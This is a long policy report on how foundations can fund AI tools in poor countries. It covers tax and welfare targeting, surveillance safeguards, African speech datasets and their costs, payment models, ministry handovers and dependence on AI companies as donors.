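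First trials have a better claim to philanthropic funding because other governments can use the results, as with trials of clinic tools. A minister who has announced a new system also gains little from finding out that it does not work. Without the withheld firms for comparison, the Indian tax department might have credited the model with every bogus firm its inspectors found. The disappointing result can save other tax offices from spending money on predictions before they have fixed their procedures. A foundation should therefore fund a trial only if the government agrees in advance to publish the results, whatever they are.

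Independent audits are also worth funding, because the organisations running these programmes tend to describe them generously. In a summary of its work in Bangladesh, GiveDirectly says that phone records "matched survey-based methods". But the survey identified 52% of the poorest households and phone records identified 32%, and GiveDirectly accepts further down the same page that the survey was more accurate.

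Auditors also need to find out whom a system harms. Between 2015 and 2019 the Dutch tax administration's software wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, a disproportionate number of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt. A parliamentary inquiry blamed biased and opaque methods, and the government resigned in 2021. The World Bank warns that weaker states may take longer to notice such mistakes, and that their citizens may have fewer ways to challenge them.

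Staff skills are harder to judge. The bank observes that governments tend to introduce AI they cannot supervise or sustain, and a ministry whose staff cannot check or update a model will depend on the model's supplier. A grant can pay for training, as Chung's team in effect did. But trained people leave, and the tool needs a salaried data specialist for as long as it is used. The ministry should create and fill that post before a foundation pays for training.

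Emergencies are the clearest case for a grant, because a state without a register of the poor cannot produce one in a few weeks. A foundation can do much of the work beforehand by paying for legal agreements with phone companies and a plan for reaching people without phones. It should leave the survey that trains the model until the crisis comes, because the model goes out of date. When the Togo model or its phone data were about 18 months old, the model's precision fell by 10 to 14%, which erased nearly all of its advantage over choosing whole areas. The survey used to train the Bangladesh model cost about $47,000, so a foundation could afford a new one.

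### Surveillance and the appearance of reform

Critics can object that such tools help governments watch and control people. Phone records show whom people call and where they travel, so a state that can use them to find poor families could also use them to find protesters. The danger is real, because governments in poorer countries already buy AI for surveillance and for identifying people by their faces or fingerprints.

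The researchers in Bangladesh asked each surveyed household for consent. The phone companies' staff calculated 1,578 measures of phone use themselves, removed names and phone numbers, and put the results on an isolated government server. Neither the researchers nor the government saw call records that identified people.

These protections would be hard to keep in a national programme. Officials would have to link scores to names to pay people, and asking 41 million households for consent would use up much of the saving. GiveDirectly found one-off approval from the regulator too slow and wants permanent arrangements for using phone data. These would help in a cyclone, but they would also remove a chance for someone outside the programme to refuse use of the data.

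The other objection is that AI lets a weak government look as if it is reforming. The government can announce a system that detects fraud, collect praise and grants, and still take no action against powerful people. Researchers can use audit data to predict which Brazilian municipalities are at high risk of corruption, but the World Bank notes that nobody has yet used those predictions for enforcement.

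Supporters of these grants reply that a foundation can fund only governments that show political will, in line with Rethink Priorities' advice. A minister's promise is poor evidence of that will. Before it receives any software, a tax authority could show it by cancelling the registrations of 50 firms that inspectors have already proved bogus, including some with powerful customers. A welfare ministry could publish its rules for choosing recipients and hear appeals. Such tests cost very little, and the foundation can withhold the grant if a government fails them.

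The reply works well against the appearance of reform, where the main loss is money and a foundation can stop paying. It works less well against surveillance. Conditions on payment are not enough there, because a later government can misuse a database after the grant has ended, and the foundation cannot take back the skills and legal powers it helped to create. The foundation should also insist that phone companies keep the raw records, that the law bars the police from accessing the scores, and that the ministry deletes the scores once it has paid people. If courts cannot enforce those limits, or the government already uses phone data against its opponents, the foundation should refuse to fund the work.

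Refusing to help build such a system also has a downside. Without phone records, rural Togo would have used a cruder rule that missed more of the poor. In countries where a foundation considers the risk too great, it can still give cash to everyone in the poorest villages.

### Signs that should stop a grant

The grant agreement should list these signs, with dates and numbers:

- Officials receive the output but do not act on it. If inspectors confirm 100 bogus firms and the department has cancelled only a few registrations six months later, a better model will not help.
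- Officials accept every recommendation. Staff who never override a tool are probably not checking it.
- People who lose a benefit or face an inspection cannot find out why, or have nobody to appeal to.
- Another agency, especially the police, asks for the data or the scores. The foundation should suspend payment at the request, without waiting to see how the ministry responds.
- The ministry or its supplier refuses to let outsiders test the system, or withholds its error rates for women, minorities and remote districts.
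- Nobody has updated the model since conditions changed, or the official responsible for it has left and the ministry has not found a replacement.

Some of these faults can be fixed, and a foundation might allow three months to make a new appointment or set up an appeals procedure. It should allow no time if officials are using the system to track or punish people. The foundation also has to consider who relies on the tool. Clinics still need their deliveries if an allocation system fails, so the ministry should keep its old method ready and practise using it once a year.

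## Local-language data and other shared inputs

AI tools for clinics, farms and government offices often need the same inputs to work in a poor country. In western Kenya, tools for giving farm advice, assisting clinic staff and answering questions about benefits would all have to work in spoken Dholuo. They would also need to keep working when the network fails, and someone would have to test their answers. A donor can pay for these inputs once instead of paying each developer to produce its own.

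### Why firms supply too little, and where they supply it anyway

An openly published dataset is a public good, but no single company has much reason to provide one, because its competitors could use it free. A company that keeps its data private has an advantage, but every other developer must then collect the same data again. Current tuberculosis software, for example, does worse on children because developers have so few of their X-rays. Edwin Klinkenberg of Delft Imaging, which supplies the tuberculosis software CAD4TB, told Rethink Priorities that "lots of companies" would respond at once if somebody published about 10,000 chest X-rays of children.

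Crop data have a similar gap. Rikin Gandhi, who runs Digital Green, said that AI developers had worked almost entirely on maize, but only about 1% of the questions farmers send its chatbot are about maize. Digital Green pays local agronomists to review the chatbot's answers, which takes about 30 seconds each. Gandhi thinks 20,000 reviews could bring accuracy to around 80%. Those reviews would take roughly 170 hours, so filling this gap may cost very little.

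Approval rules have the same problem. If one company persuades a health ministry to create a process for approving AI tools, every competitor can use it too.

Firms still supply some shared inputs. Google worked with African universities and other local groups to collect and release more than 14,100 hours of speech, as Diack, Nelson and colleagues describe in *WAXAL* (2026). Meta released speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, and *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports that the company also supported new datasets in 11 African languages, including small languages such as Bube and Karon. These companies gain when more people can use their products, and collecting speech costs them little.

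*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments, philanthropies and technology companies also launched Current AI, with $400 million for datasets, open-source tools and other public goods. A funder should ask which languages and diseases none of these efforts cover.

### What Rethink Priorities recommended

Rethink Priorities did a study for Coefficient Giving to find grants that would help many developers at once. Its researchers listed 60 barriers to launching AI tools in low- and middle-income countries. Only six are specific to AI. Another 20 affect any digital technology, and 34 affect almost any development project.

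The study rated 15 barriers as the most serious, and five of those as ones this kind of grant could address. It examined four of the five in detail: missing local data, poor connections and equipment, misunderstandings between developers and decision makers, and regulation. It did not explore the fifth, users' inability to pay, in the same detail, though a tool with excellent language data can still fail because users cannot afford it.

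The researchers considered 23 solutions to the four barriers and judged eight "likely promising". They had medium confidence ("medium to high" in the study's summary) in only one, which was helping charities adapt leading models to languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Swahili. For languages with very little data, they recommended collecting it from scratch.

These ratings combine the beliefs of three people, who each voted on whether a solution was promising and gave a range for how sure they were. The vote of the researcher who had studied the barrier most closely counted for half, and the other two counted for a quarter each. The team converted the probabilities to odds before combining them. If the lead researcher thought a solution 80% likely to be promising and the others said 70% and 40%, the combined figure would be 69%. The team repeated the calculation 5,000 times with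 values drawn from each person's range.

The researchers call the results subjective, and their evidence was thin in places. They spent about four hours researching whether offline AI was ready to use, and most of the praise for it came from people who build it. They interviewed 13 people, none of them policymakers, which weakens their conclusions about regulation. Several interviewees came from organisations that had already launched a tool and so had overcome the barriers they described. The interviews may therefore have missed obstacles that stop projects entirely, although the researchers also sought out critics.

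The favourite recommendation has also become outdated quickly. Its main example was Jacaranda Health, a charity that answers questions from about 650,000 mothers. Jacaranda spent $50,000 learning to adapt a model and then about $3,000 on each further language. But Jay Patel, its director of technology, says he would not train his own model if he were starting today. He would use a leading model unmodified and put the effort into safety, testing and local detail.

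### How a speech dataset is made

Recorded speech is often scarcer than text, and voice tools for people who cannot read depend on it. When Jacaranda expanded to Ghana, it found little written Twi and even less recorded Twi.

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kenyan project that recorded about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali, with funding from the Gates Foundation. About 4,700 people used a phone app to read sentences aloud or talk for up to 90 seconds about a question or picture. Farming and food made up the largest share of the prompts. About three quarters of the recordings were free speech, which is closer than reading aloud to how people would talk to an advice line.

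The app checked each recording for background noise before accepting it, and reviewers then listened to it. They rejected 6% to 17% of the recordings of unscripted speech, depending on the language. Native speakers transcribed the recordings word for word and marked any words borrowed from another language, and a second group checked the transcripts. The team set aside 15% of the data for development and testing, and kept each speaker from appearing in both the training and test recordings, because a model might otherwise score well by recognising familiar voices.

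Speakers earned $16 for each accepted hour and transcribers $38 an hour. If the transcribers' rate is also per recorded hour, the two payments total $54 per hour of speech, before the cost of review, travel, staff and software. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) puts the full cost at $100 to $150 an hour at best, and at about $345 for the Hausa part of a Nigerian project. At those rates, 3,000 hours would cost between $300,000 and just over $1 million.

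Transcribing speech takes far more work in some languages than in others. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports on ten people who corrected computer-made transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali. Each hour of speech took them 30 to 36 hours, compared with the usual three to six for professional transcription in English. Few people write Bambara, and most of the transcribers who answered a survey had studied its written form for less than three years. At $38 per recorded hour, the transcribers would have earned little more than $1 per hour of work.

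The speakers may also differ from the people a donor wants to reach. In the Kenyan data, 64% of speakers had education beyond secondary school and fewer than 3% had only primary schooling. The app often failed on older, cheaper phones, which excluded some people. A donor who wants a service for poor farmers could pay for a smaller set of recordings from older, less educated people.

### What each extra hour buys

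In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) measured how much additional training data improves speech recognition. They trained OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on different amounts of Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The cost column assumes $150 per hour of speech data.

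| Hours of Kinyarwanda speech | Word error rate | Cost of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | – |
| 50 | 12.5% | $7,500 |
| 200 | 9.8% | $30,000 |
| 500 | 8.2% | $75,000 |
| About 1,400 | 7.1% | $210,000 |

The first $7,500 spent on Kinyarwanda recordings cut errors by 32 per 100 words, and the last $180,000 cut them by fewer than three. A donor could pay for 50 hours of recordings in each of 28 languages for the price of the full Kinyarwanda collection.

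Fifty hours will often be too little, though. The Kinyarwanda recordings had little background noise, and Akera and colleagues tested the model on similar ones. When they trained Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu, the median error rate was still 26%. In 39% of the worst cases, the supposedly correct transcript was noisy or unclear. Checking transcripts carefully may therefore be a better use of money than making more recordings.

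Google's project had even higher error rates with spontaneous speech recorded in everyday surroundings. Diack and colleagues trained three models on its data in 19 languages. Whisper's average error rate fell from 122% to 51%, a drop of 58%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words that nobody said.) Whisper had been almost useless in these languages, so it is a poor baseline for judging what the data added. Meta's free model MMS already had an error rate of 51% in the 17 languages it covered. After training, it reached 42% across all 19.

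A fairer comparison is with the best free model, and against that the gain is a drop of about nine points. At 42%, a voice service would still have to repeat each question back to the user before answering.

Computer-generated speech can reduce the cost of training speech recognition systems. DeRenzi and colleagues used language models to write sentences and other software to read them aloud, for less than 1% of the cost of human recordings. In Hausa, 250 hours of human recordings plus 250 hours of generated speech worked as well as 500 hours of human recordings. The gains were small in Chichewa and inconsistent in Dholuo. All the generated voices were male, so developers should check that the resulting system understands women.

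### Whether leading models will catch up anyway

The main objection to these grants is that leading models keep improving in African languages, so a grant may bring only a temporary advantage. Patel's change of mind and some older test results support this objection. OpenAI's own figures, cited by Rethink Priorities, show accuracy on science questions in Hausa rising from 6% with GPT-3.5 to 71% with GPT-4o.

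Other measurements show a persistent gap between English and African languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model. From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in African languages, so the gap grew from 25 points to 43. Translating the questions into English closed part of this gap. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than in African languages on average. But in one simple task, sorting texts by topic, Google's Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

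Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 all date from 2024, so these scores cannot show how large the gap is for the leading models of late 2026. Comparing small and large versions of one model also gives little evidence about change over time.

The trend in the cost of use is clearer. Language models split text into short pieces called tokens, and firms usually charge by the token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counts how many more tokens the same text takes in African languages than in English. Amharic took 9.7 times as many with Meta's Llama 3.1, but 3.1 times as many with Llama 4. The ratio for Swahili fell less, from 2.0 to 1.7. One of OpenAI's newer systems for splitting text still needs 7.4 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, so a charity in Ethiopia could pay several times what an English-language service pays for the same conversation.

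The objection also assumes that models would improve at the same pace without grants, but some of their progress so far may depend on earlier grants. *Omnilingual ASR* lists African Next Voices, a Gates-funded project led by universities in Kenya and South Africa and a Nigerian organisation, among its sources of partner-created speech data.

Cheap local-language data can be worth funding even if leading AI models will soon handle the language without it. In a hypothetical example, suppose $30,000 of recordings lets a voice service for farmers start two years earlier than it otherwise could. If 20,000 farmers each gain $1 a year after running costs, the earlier start is worth $40,000. If the service starts only one year earlier, the benefit is $20,000, which is less than the recordings cost.

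The objection is strongest for general text in Swahili or Hausa and for models that charities have adapted themselves, because a better leading model can make both obsolete within a year. Data on facts that nobody has put online, such as what a local crop disease looks like or which drugs a district's clinics stock, should stay useful for longer. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) found that open models lacked knowledge of African culture even when asked in English, so improving their language skills alone would not fill such gaps.

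Recordings of real users, with their accents, background noise and mixed languages, should also stay useful, because every new model needs testing on them. But the communities that supply these recordings may not want them published. One expert told Rethink Priorities that speakers of very small languages often want full control of their recordings. A donor that requires open release should agree on this with the community before recording starts.

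### Tests, offline tools and approval rules

Rethink Priorities thinks that language tests already have enough support from African researchers, an American university and an Emirati one. But a public test becomes less informative once developers train on similar material. Meta trained its MMS speech model on part of FLEURS, a well-known speech collection. The model's error rate on six African languages in FLEURS was 36%, compared with 51% on Google's recordings, though differences in the languages tested may explain some of the gap. Paying to keep some test recordings secret, and to replace them regularly, would therefore be more useful than another public test.

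Maëlle-Marie Corso of PATH, a global health nonprofit, suggests that regulators endorse national test datasets that reflect their countries' populations. Developers would then not each have to collect local data to prove that a tool works. Rethink Priorities did not have time to assess this idea, but the idea looks better than most of the 23 solutions they did assess, because a single dataset could help developers, buyers and regulators.

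Offline tools are a weaker case for a shared grant, since a firm can sell the equipment. A small server can run a language model and let cheap phones connect to it by Wi-Fi, without the internet. Crisis Cognition expects to sell one for about $500. Its co-founder, Evert Bopp, suggests that 100 people could share a server, which would cost $5 each before power and repairs. Rethink Priorities understands that the server answers only fairly simple questions and does not process images, so a clinic would probably need something more expensive. A grant could pay for a design that anyone may copy and for a trial to see whether people use it.

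The researchers argue that an offline model only has to improve on what people have now, which may be no access to an expert. That standard is reasonable for looking up a vaccination schedule, but a model used for diagnosis needs a safety test first.

Donors have a longer history of funding work on approval rules. The Gates Foundation gave $12.5 million to start an effort to harmonise African medicine rules, which led to a model law in 2016. The organisers missed their target of having 25 countries adopt it by 2020. An East African programme did better and helped cut registration times by about half, though some national agencies took part more than others. Corso also described a plan for PATH to help one African regulator work with ten companies that make AI mental health tools. The companies would get a decision, and the regulator would publish guidance that others could follow. A donor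 should pay for that guidance and let the companies pay for their own applications.

### The AI Access Initiative

Kanika Bahl wants to organise much of this work on a larger scale. She led Evidence Action, a US nonprofit whose low-cost health programmes have reached more than 500 million people, and announced in December 2025 that she would step down to run the AI Access Initiative. *Why AI for good still isn't scaling* (Cheney, 2025) reports that the initiative began inside Evidence Action and will become a separate organisation. Bahl complains that too many pilots end in "digital graveyards" because nobody planned how to expand them.

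Before the launch, Bahl's team published an analysis concluding that AI's benefits in poor countries will depend more on equipment, local data and government support than on new models. The team also chose three candidate projects: software that advises clinic staff, weather forecasts for small farmers, and health information sent directly to the public. Bahl hopes to reach tens of millions of people within five years and to help governments adopt the tools. These were still plans in March 2026, when *Can a new effort scale 'AI for good'* (Cheney, 2026) described the initiative as new.

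Bahl says the initiative is "not necessarily focusing on the poorest of the poor first" and will start where progress is easiest. Starting there may help it learn quickly, but firms are most likely to serve those places without a grant. The initiative's advisers include the chief executive of Anthropic and a senior executive of Google's parent company, and Bahl was a founding member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The initiative should therefore publish how it chooses between those companies' models and others.

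Bahl also thinks typical AI grants should grow from $250,000 to $25 million. India's monsoon forecasts reached 38 million farmers for about $1 million, so a good project may need far less. A large trial of clinic software could justify a bigger grant.

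## Choosing the form of support and who pays afterwards

Whether a grant is $250,000 or $25 million, it can fail because nobody has agreed to pay for the tool after the donor stops. Donors can address this when they choose the form of support, because it affects who bears the risk of failure and who pays later. Velasco and colleagues recommend grants for early groundwork, payments tied to performance once a project has clear milestones, and more private money for mature systems. They drew these rules partly from health and climate funds and say that nobody has yet tested them on AI.

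### Competitions, purchase promises and payment for results

In a challenge fund, a donor sets a goal and invites firms or charities to compete for grants, to which they usually add their own money. *Challenge funds in international development* (Copestake and O'Riordan, 2015) explains that applicants know more than the donor about what might work, and that their competing proposals reveal some of this knowledge. Britain's grant for M-PESA came from such a fund. The method suits a problem that several capable firms could tackle in different ways. But grants to firms typically last just over two years, and M-PESA took more than three years from grant application to national launch.

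The Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund, which began in 2008, had given firms £130.6 million in grants and interest-free loans by about 2013. Its donors struggled to learn what the money achieved. In its response to an evaluation of the fund, DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, accepted that the impact figures still relied heavily on the firms' own information and on very small samples of beneficiaries. DFID's *Project Completion Review* gave one of the fund's programmes a B, which means it fell moderately short of expectations. Two annual reviews had given it the same grade.

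Good early results may also fade. A research review for DFID found that one-off grants or business services had some initial effect on firms' performance, but the effect usually did not last. A donor could hold back part of each grant until an independent check a year after the project ends.

In a purchase commitment, a donor promises to buy a product if somebody develops it to an agreed standard. In the best-known example, the Gates Foundation and several governments committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Critics pointed out that drug companies had already nearly finished suitable vaccines, so the promise may have rewarded some work they would have done anyway.

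An AI product that meets the agreed standard in three years may be worse than a free one available by then. A purchase commitment therefore suits a narrow product that outsiders can test, such as software that detects tuberculosis on children's X-rays. The donor could promise to buy 500,000 readings from any firm whose software passes a secret test, as long as no cheaper product does equally well.

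A donor can also pay only after someone confirms a result. In Jiangsu, China, health workers received a payment for each malaria case they entered in the national disease surveillance system. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) reports that data quality improved considerably. The usual danger is that people produce whatever the donor counts, and a payment per case rewards inventing cases. This is why Maisha Meds uses software to check photographs of malaria tests in Kenyan drug shops. Payment for results works best when cheating is hard and the recipient can afford to wait for the money. Small charities usually can't, so they need an investor or another donor to advance it.

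### Free computing, lent engineers and eight charities

In January 2025 the Agency Fund, OpenAI and the Center for Global Development began a year-long programme for eight nonprofits. OpenAI provided credits to use its models, and the Agency Fund's technical staff worked inside the nonprofits. The table shows the first-year results reported in the Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*.

| Organisation | AI tool | First-year result |
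|---|---|---|
| Rocket Learning, India | WhatsApp helper for daycare workers | Strong engagement in pilots; agreements to reach more than 400,000 workers |
| Digital Green, India, Kenya and Ethiopia | FarmerChat | 1.1 million installs; 70% of active users said they had adopted a practice |
| Youth Impact, Botswana and India | Maths assessment by phone | More than 75,000 pupils reached in Karnataka, India |
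| Reach Digital Health, South Africa | Conversational surveys for mothers | Fewer survey replies than with fixed text messages, but up to 42% more messages from mothers |
| Jacaranda Health, Kenya | Voice answers for mothers | Word error rate cut from 89% to 15%; answers in about two minutes |
| Precision Development, India | Coffee-growing advice | Working prototype; comparison with human-written messages under way |
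| Udhyam, India | Mentor for school entrepreneurship courses | Tool built; tests of students' sense of agency still to come |
| Noora Health, India, Bangladesh and Indonesia | Draft replies for nurses | Faster replies; users returned with more questions |

These results mostly measure the tools' output and use, and none shows that anyone became healthier, learned more or earned more. That is reasonable after one year, but it means the programme does not give donors proof that the tools deserve expansion. Reach's result is the most informative because it came from a randomised evaluation and included the bad news that a conversational format seems to have made the survey more tiresome to complete.

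The lent engineers probably helped most with choices that a small charity could easily get wrong. Youth Impact found that using three programs in sequence, to transcribe speech, write a reply and read it aloud, cost less and worked better than using a model that talks in real time. Jacaranda learned that much of the delay in its answers came from the phone company, so a faster model would have helped little.

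Free computing suits short experiments like these. The typical failure comes later, when a team has built a service around something it cannot afford. A reader described a couple of such cases in Tanzania in a comment on *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (McCann, 2012). The programmes "simply hit the wall" after their test phase because nobody was willing or able to buy the software.

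Lending engineers creates a different problem, since the charity may be unable to maintain what they built. Their time also tends to be missing from the accounts. Huang and colleagues found that digital health projects understated their costs by leaving out donated staff time, donated equipment and discounts from phone companies. A donor should record all of these at market prices and ask the charity to hire its own engineer before the lent ones leave.

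### Grants to ministries

A grant to a ministry makes sense when the ministry would run the tool anyway. In the Philippines, about 40% of children who start school leave by Grade 10. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* describes work with the education department on a model that predicts who will drop out. The nonprofit is also improving enrolment records and training officials to act on the predictions. The department will own and run the system. The paper gives no figures yet on whether fewer pupils drop out.

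Other funders also favour institutions. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation have announced $7.5 million for a centre that will expand AI tools in health, farming and education. Cheney (2025) reports in *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* that the McGovern Foundation made 149 grants worth more than $75 million in 2025, with more emphasis on helping communities and public bodies use technology than on new technology itself.

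A ministry may formally own a system without controlling it. Kenya's government managed the electronic medical records in its public clinics, but a partner funded by the US aid agency USAID ran the server. The system went offline when the United States froze its aid in early 2025, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, and clinics across the country reportedly went back to paper. That May, the health minister announced that Kenya would move this and other USAID-supported systems to local servers (allAfrica's *Kenya to Repatriate Health Data After Trump-Era USAID Cuts*). Moving the server earlier would have been much less disruptive.

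Money for software may also be wasted if the service around it isn't funded too. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* (Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 461 Rwandan health centres that used a text-message reporting system. Mothers' and children's use of health services increased only where the centres also received extra staff, equipment, training and supervision.

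### Telecentres and Uganda's halt to new pilots

Around 2000, donors paid for telecentres, which offered villagers shared computers and internet access. Mayanja's *African Community Telecentres* reviewed centres in Mozambique, Mali, Tanzania and Uganda and found that almost all depended on donors. After nearly three years of pilots, people were increasingly worried about how the centres would survive.

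A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu tried to make telecentres pay for themselves. Private operators opened 36 between November 2001 and February 2004, and 32 had closed by May 2005. *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters* (2008) reports that 85% of the operators interviewed named money as a major cause. Most of the 42 centres that a local nonprofit ran in the same area stayed open. The nonprofit may have had other money to cover losses, so this does not show that nonprofits run telecentres more efficiently.

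Operators satisfied with their technical and other support kept their centres open about a year longer on average. Some of the others may have blamed the support company for a business that was failing anyway. But centres with a trained operator also lasted longer, which suggests that support and skills mattered as well as income.

About 23 of 36 mobile-health projects in Uganda in 2008 and 2009 never got beyond a pilot, according to *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 2013). Stopping can be a good decision if the pilot shows that an idea doesn't work. More seriously, after some 500 mobile-health studies worldwide, researchers still knew almost nothing about which projects were effective or how many people would use them.

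The Ugandan pilots also duplicated each other. McCann, who worked for UNICEF in Uganda, complained that a project tracking drug shortages on Samsung phones in one district probably could not share data with a similar project using BlackBerries in another. In January 2012 the health ministry halted new projects that lacked its approval until it could write national guidelines (Zere). It wanted future projects to exchange data with its own systems and to have a way to continue.

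McCann welcomed the halt, but his employer, UNICEF, stood to gain from it because it had developed the software behind mTrac, one of the few projects the ministry allowed to expand. A reader of his article warned that central control could also do harm, and described a remote district elsewhere in East Africa that had to replace a system it used well with an unfinished national one.

mTrac lets health workers text weekly reports on diseases and malaria drugs from their own phones. It used the ministry's existing forms and fed the national database, and by March 2013 it covered every government clinic. Over 18 months, the share of clinics without the main malaria drugs fell from 25% to 14%, although there was no comparison group. Starting it cost about $4.5 million, mostly from foreign donors. The ministry later took over the internet connections and software maintenance but not the cost of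 the text messages, so even this success still needed someone else's money.

Pilots continued in Uganda after the halt. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda’s New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) counts more than 50 in the previous decade, many of them now redundant, and reports that the government was again calling for an end to pilots. One ministry cannot easily stop duplication while each donor wants its own project.

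### Warning signs in a proposal

A donor can see many of these problems before paying anything:

- **Nobody in particular will pay later.** "The government" is too vague. The applicant should name the office, the yearly amount and the date when it will take over.
- **The future payer has no budget line.** The applicant should show an entry in next year's budget, not just a letter of support.
- **Staff will have to enter the same data twice.** Promises to connect systems later are unreliable. McCann describes a US firm that told Uganda's education ministry its software could share data, and a year later had still written only one sentence of instructions. The donor should watch a real record pass between the two systems.
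- **The main measure of success is downloads.** Someone who installs an app and never opens it again counts as much as a daily user. The number of people still using it after three months is more useful.
- **Basic facts are missing.** Fairless reports that a survey of 44 community health worker programmes using AI had trouble finding out even which models some of them used. Only a few were being rigorously evaluated.

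### Running costs for a million users

Suppose a voice service gives health advice to one million people, and each asks ten questions a year. The prices below are invented, and a donor should replace them with the applicant's own. In this example, the price of the AI model halves every year and the other prices stay the same.

| Cost | Assumption | Year 1 | Year 5 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
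| AI model, including speech | 2 cents a question at first | $200,000 | $12,500 | $387,500 |
| Calls and messages | 2 cents a question | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Nurses for difficult questions | 2% of questions, $1 each | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Training new users | 200,000 people a year, $1 each | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Engineers and medical updates | Fixed team | $300,000 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
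| Safety and accuracy tests | Fixed programme | $100,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,200,000** | **$1,012,500** | **$5,387,500** |

The model's price falls by 94%, but the yearly cost of the service falls by only 16%. Five years of the service would have cost $6 million if the model's price had stayed the same, and still $5 million if the model had been free.

Cheaper models can also lead to more use. If each person asks 30 questions in the fifth year instead of ten, the model still costs only $37,500, but calls and nurses together cost $1.2 million. The total rises to about $1.84 million, 50% more than in the first year. The extra answers may be worth it, but whoever takes over the service needs to know about the higher cost.

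Better models could save more by reducing the work people do. If the share of questions that need a nurse falls from 2% to 1%, the service saves $100,000 a year, as much as it saves from the first halving of the model's price. Noora Health's tool, which drafts replies for clinicians to check, might save money in this way. But the charity found that the quality of the drafts depended heavily on the medical material used to produce them, which somebody has to keep up to date. Frequent new models also require more testing.

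A donor who pays for three years would spend $3.35 million and leave about $2 million for someone else to pay. A gradual handover would be safer. If the health ministry pays a quarter of the cost in the third year, half in the fourth and three quarters in the fifth, its first bill is about $260,000. If the ministry fails to pay, the donor finds out while there is still time to look for another payer or close the service properly.

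### AI companies as donors

AI companies increasingly act as donors. OpenAI is a partner in Horizon1000, a programme for African clinics, and Google and Meta have released speech data and models.

The main concern is that free access helps a company build a market. A charity or ministry designs its service around the company's model, trains its staff to use it, and then finds it hard to leave when the company starts charging. Tomlinson and colleagues raised a similar worry about phone companies in 2013. Many of the calls to expand mobile health at a South African conference came from industry representatives, who the researchers suspected cared more about market share than health. AI companies have plenty of commercial reasons to establish themselves in these countries. Velasco and colleagues report that Microsoft has announced investments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia and $300 million in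 South Africa.

A company's gifts can also make people less willing to criticize it. A charity that needs another year of free credits has a reason to keep quiet if the company's product does poorly in a test.

The case for accepting the gifts is that AI companies have technology and skills that no foundation can match. Their engineers know how the models fail, and only they can fix the leading models. In Goldstein's podcast *Where AI Meets Development with Temina Madon and Han Sheng Chia*, Madon gives the example of "rust", which means something different on wheat, on other crops and on a nail. A charity can build these distinctions into its own farming service, but a company can build them into a product that everyone uses. Chia, who directs AI work at the Center for Global Development, considers it an open question whether charities should pass such knowledge back to the companies. Farmers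 elsewhere might benefit, but the company would also receive valuable data for free.

The argument is convincing for engineers' time but much less so for free use of a model, which accounts for only 7% of the five-year cost in the example above. A charity that signs an exclusive contract to get the model free gives up a lot of bargaining power for a small saving. Cash would be better, because the charity could spend it with any supplier. Madon suggests taxing the use of models from companies that have raised more than $100 million, to pay for products for the rest of the world. Chia suggests that companies give credits to people who contribute data or use their models for social purposes. Credits would be easier to arrange than a tax, but they would keep those people tied to the same companies.

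The risk of dependence also varies. Switching to another company is fairly easy if a service only sends text to a model and receives text back. It is much harder if the current company has adapted a model using the charity's data, stores the conversations of the charity's users or runs the whole service on its own computers.

Donors can reduce the risk through the terms of the agreement. The service should use open standards, so that other software can read its records, and the charity should be able to change models without penalty. To make sure it can switch in practice, the charity could test two rival models on the same few hundred questions every year and publish the accuracy and cost of each. The company should also state what it will charge when free access ends and give at least a year's notice.

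The charity or ministry should own the conversations, recordings and corrections, and keep an up-to-date copy on a server it controls. The company should need permission to train its models on them. Abdi and colleagues want developers to test AI tools locally before use and publish how well the tools perform for African patients. The company should not be able to delay or edit those results. Where several donors share a fund, Velasco and colleagues suggest that no contributor should hold more than 20% of the votes.

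A company that mainly wants to help should find these terms easy to accept. If it refuses to let the charity switch models, the donor can pay for a rival's model instead, for at most $200,000 a year in the example above.
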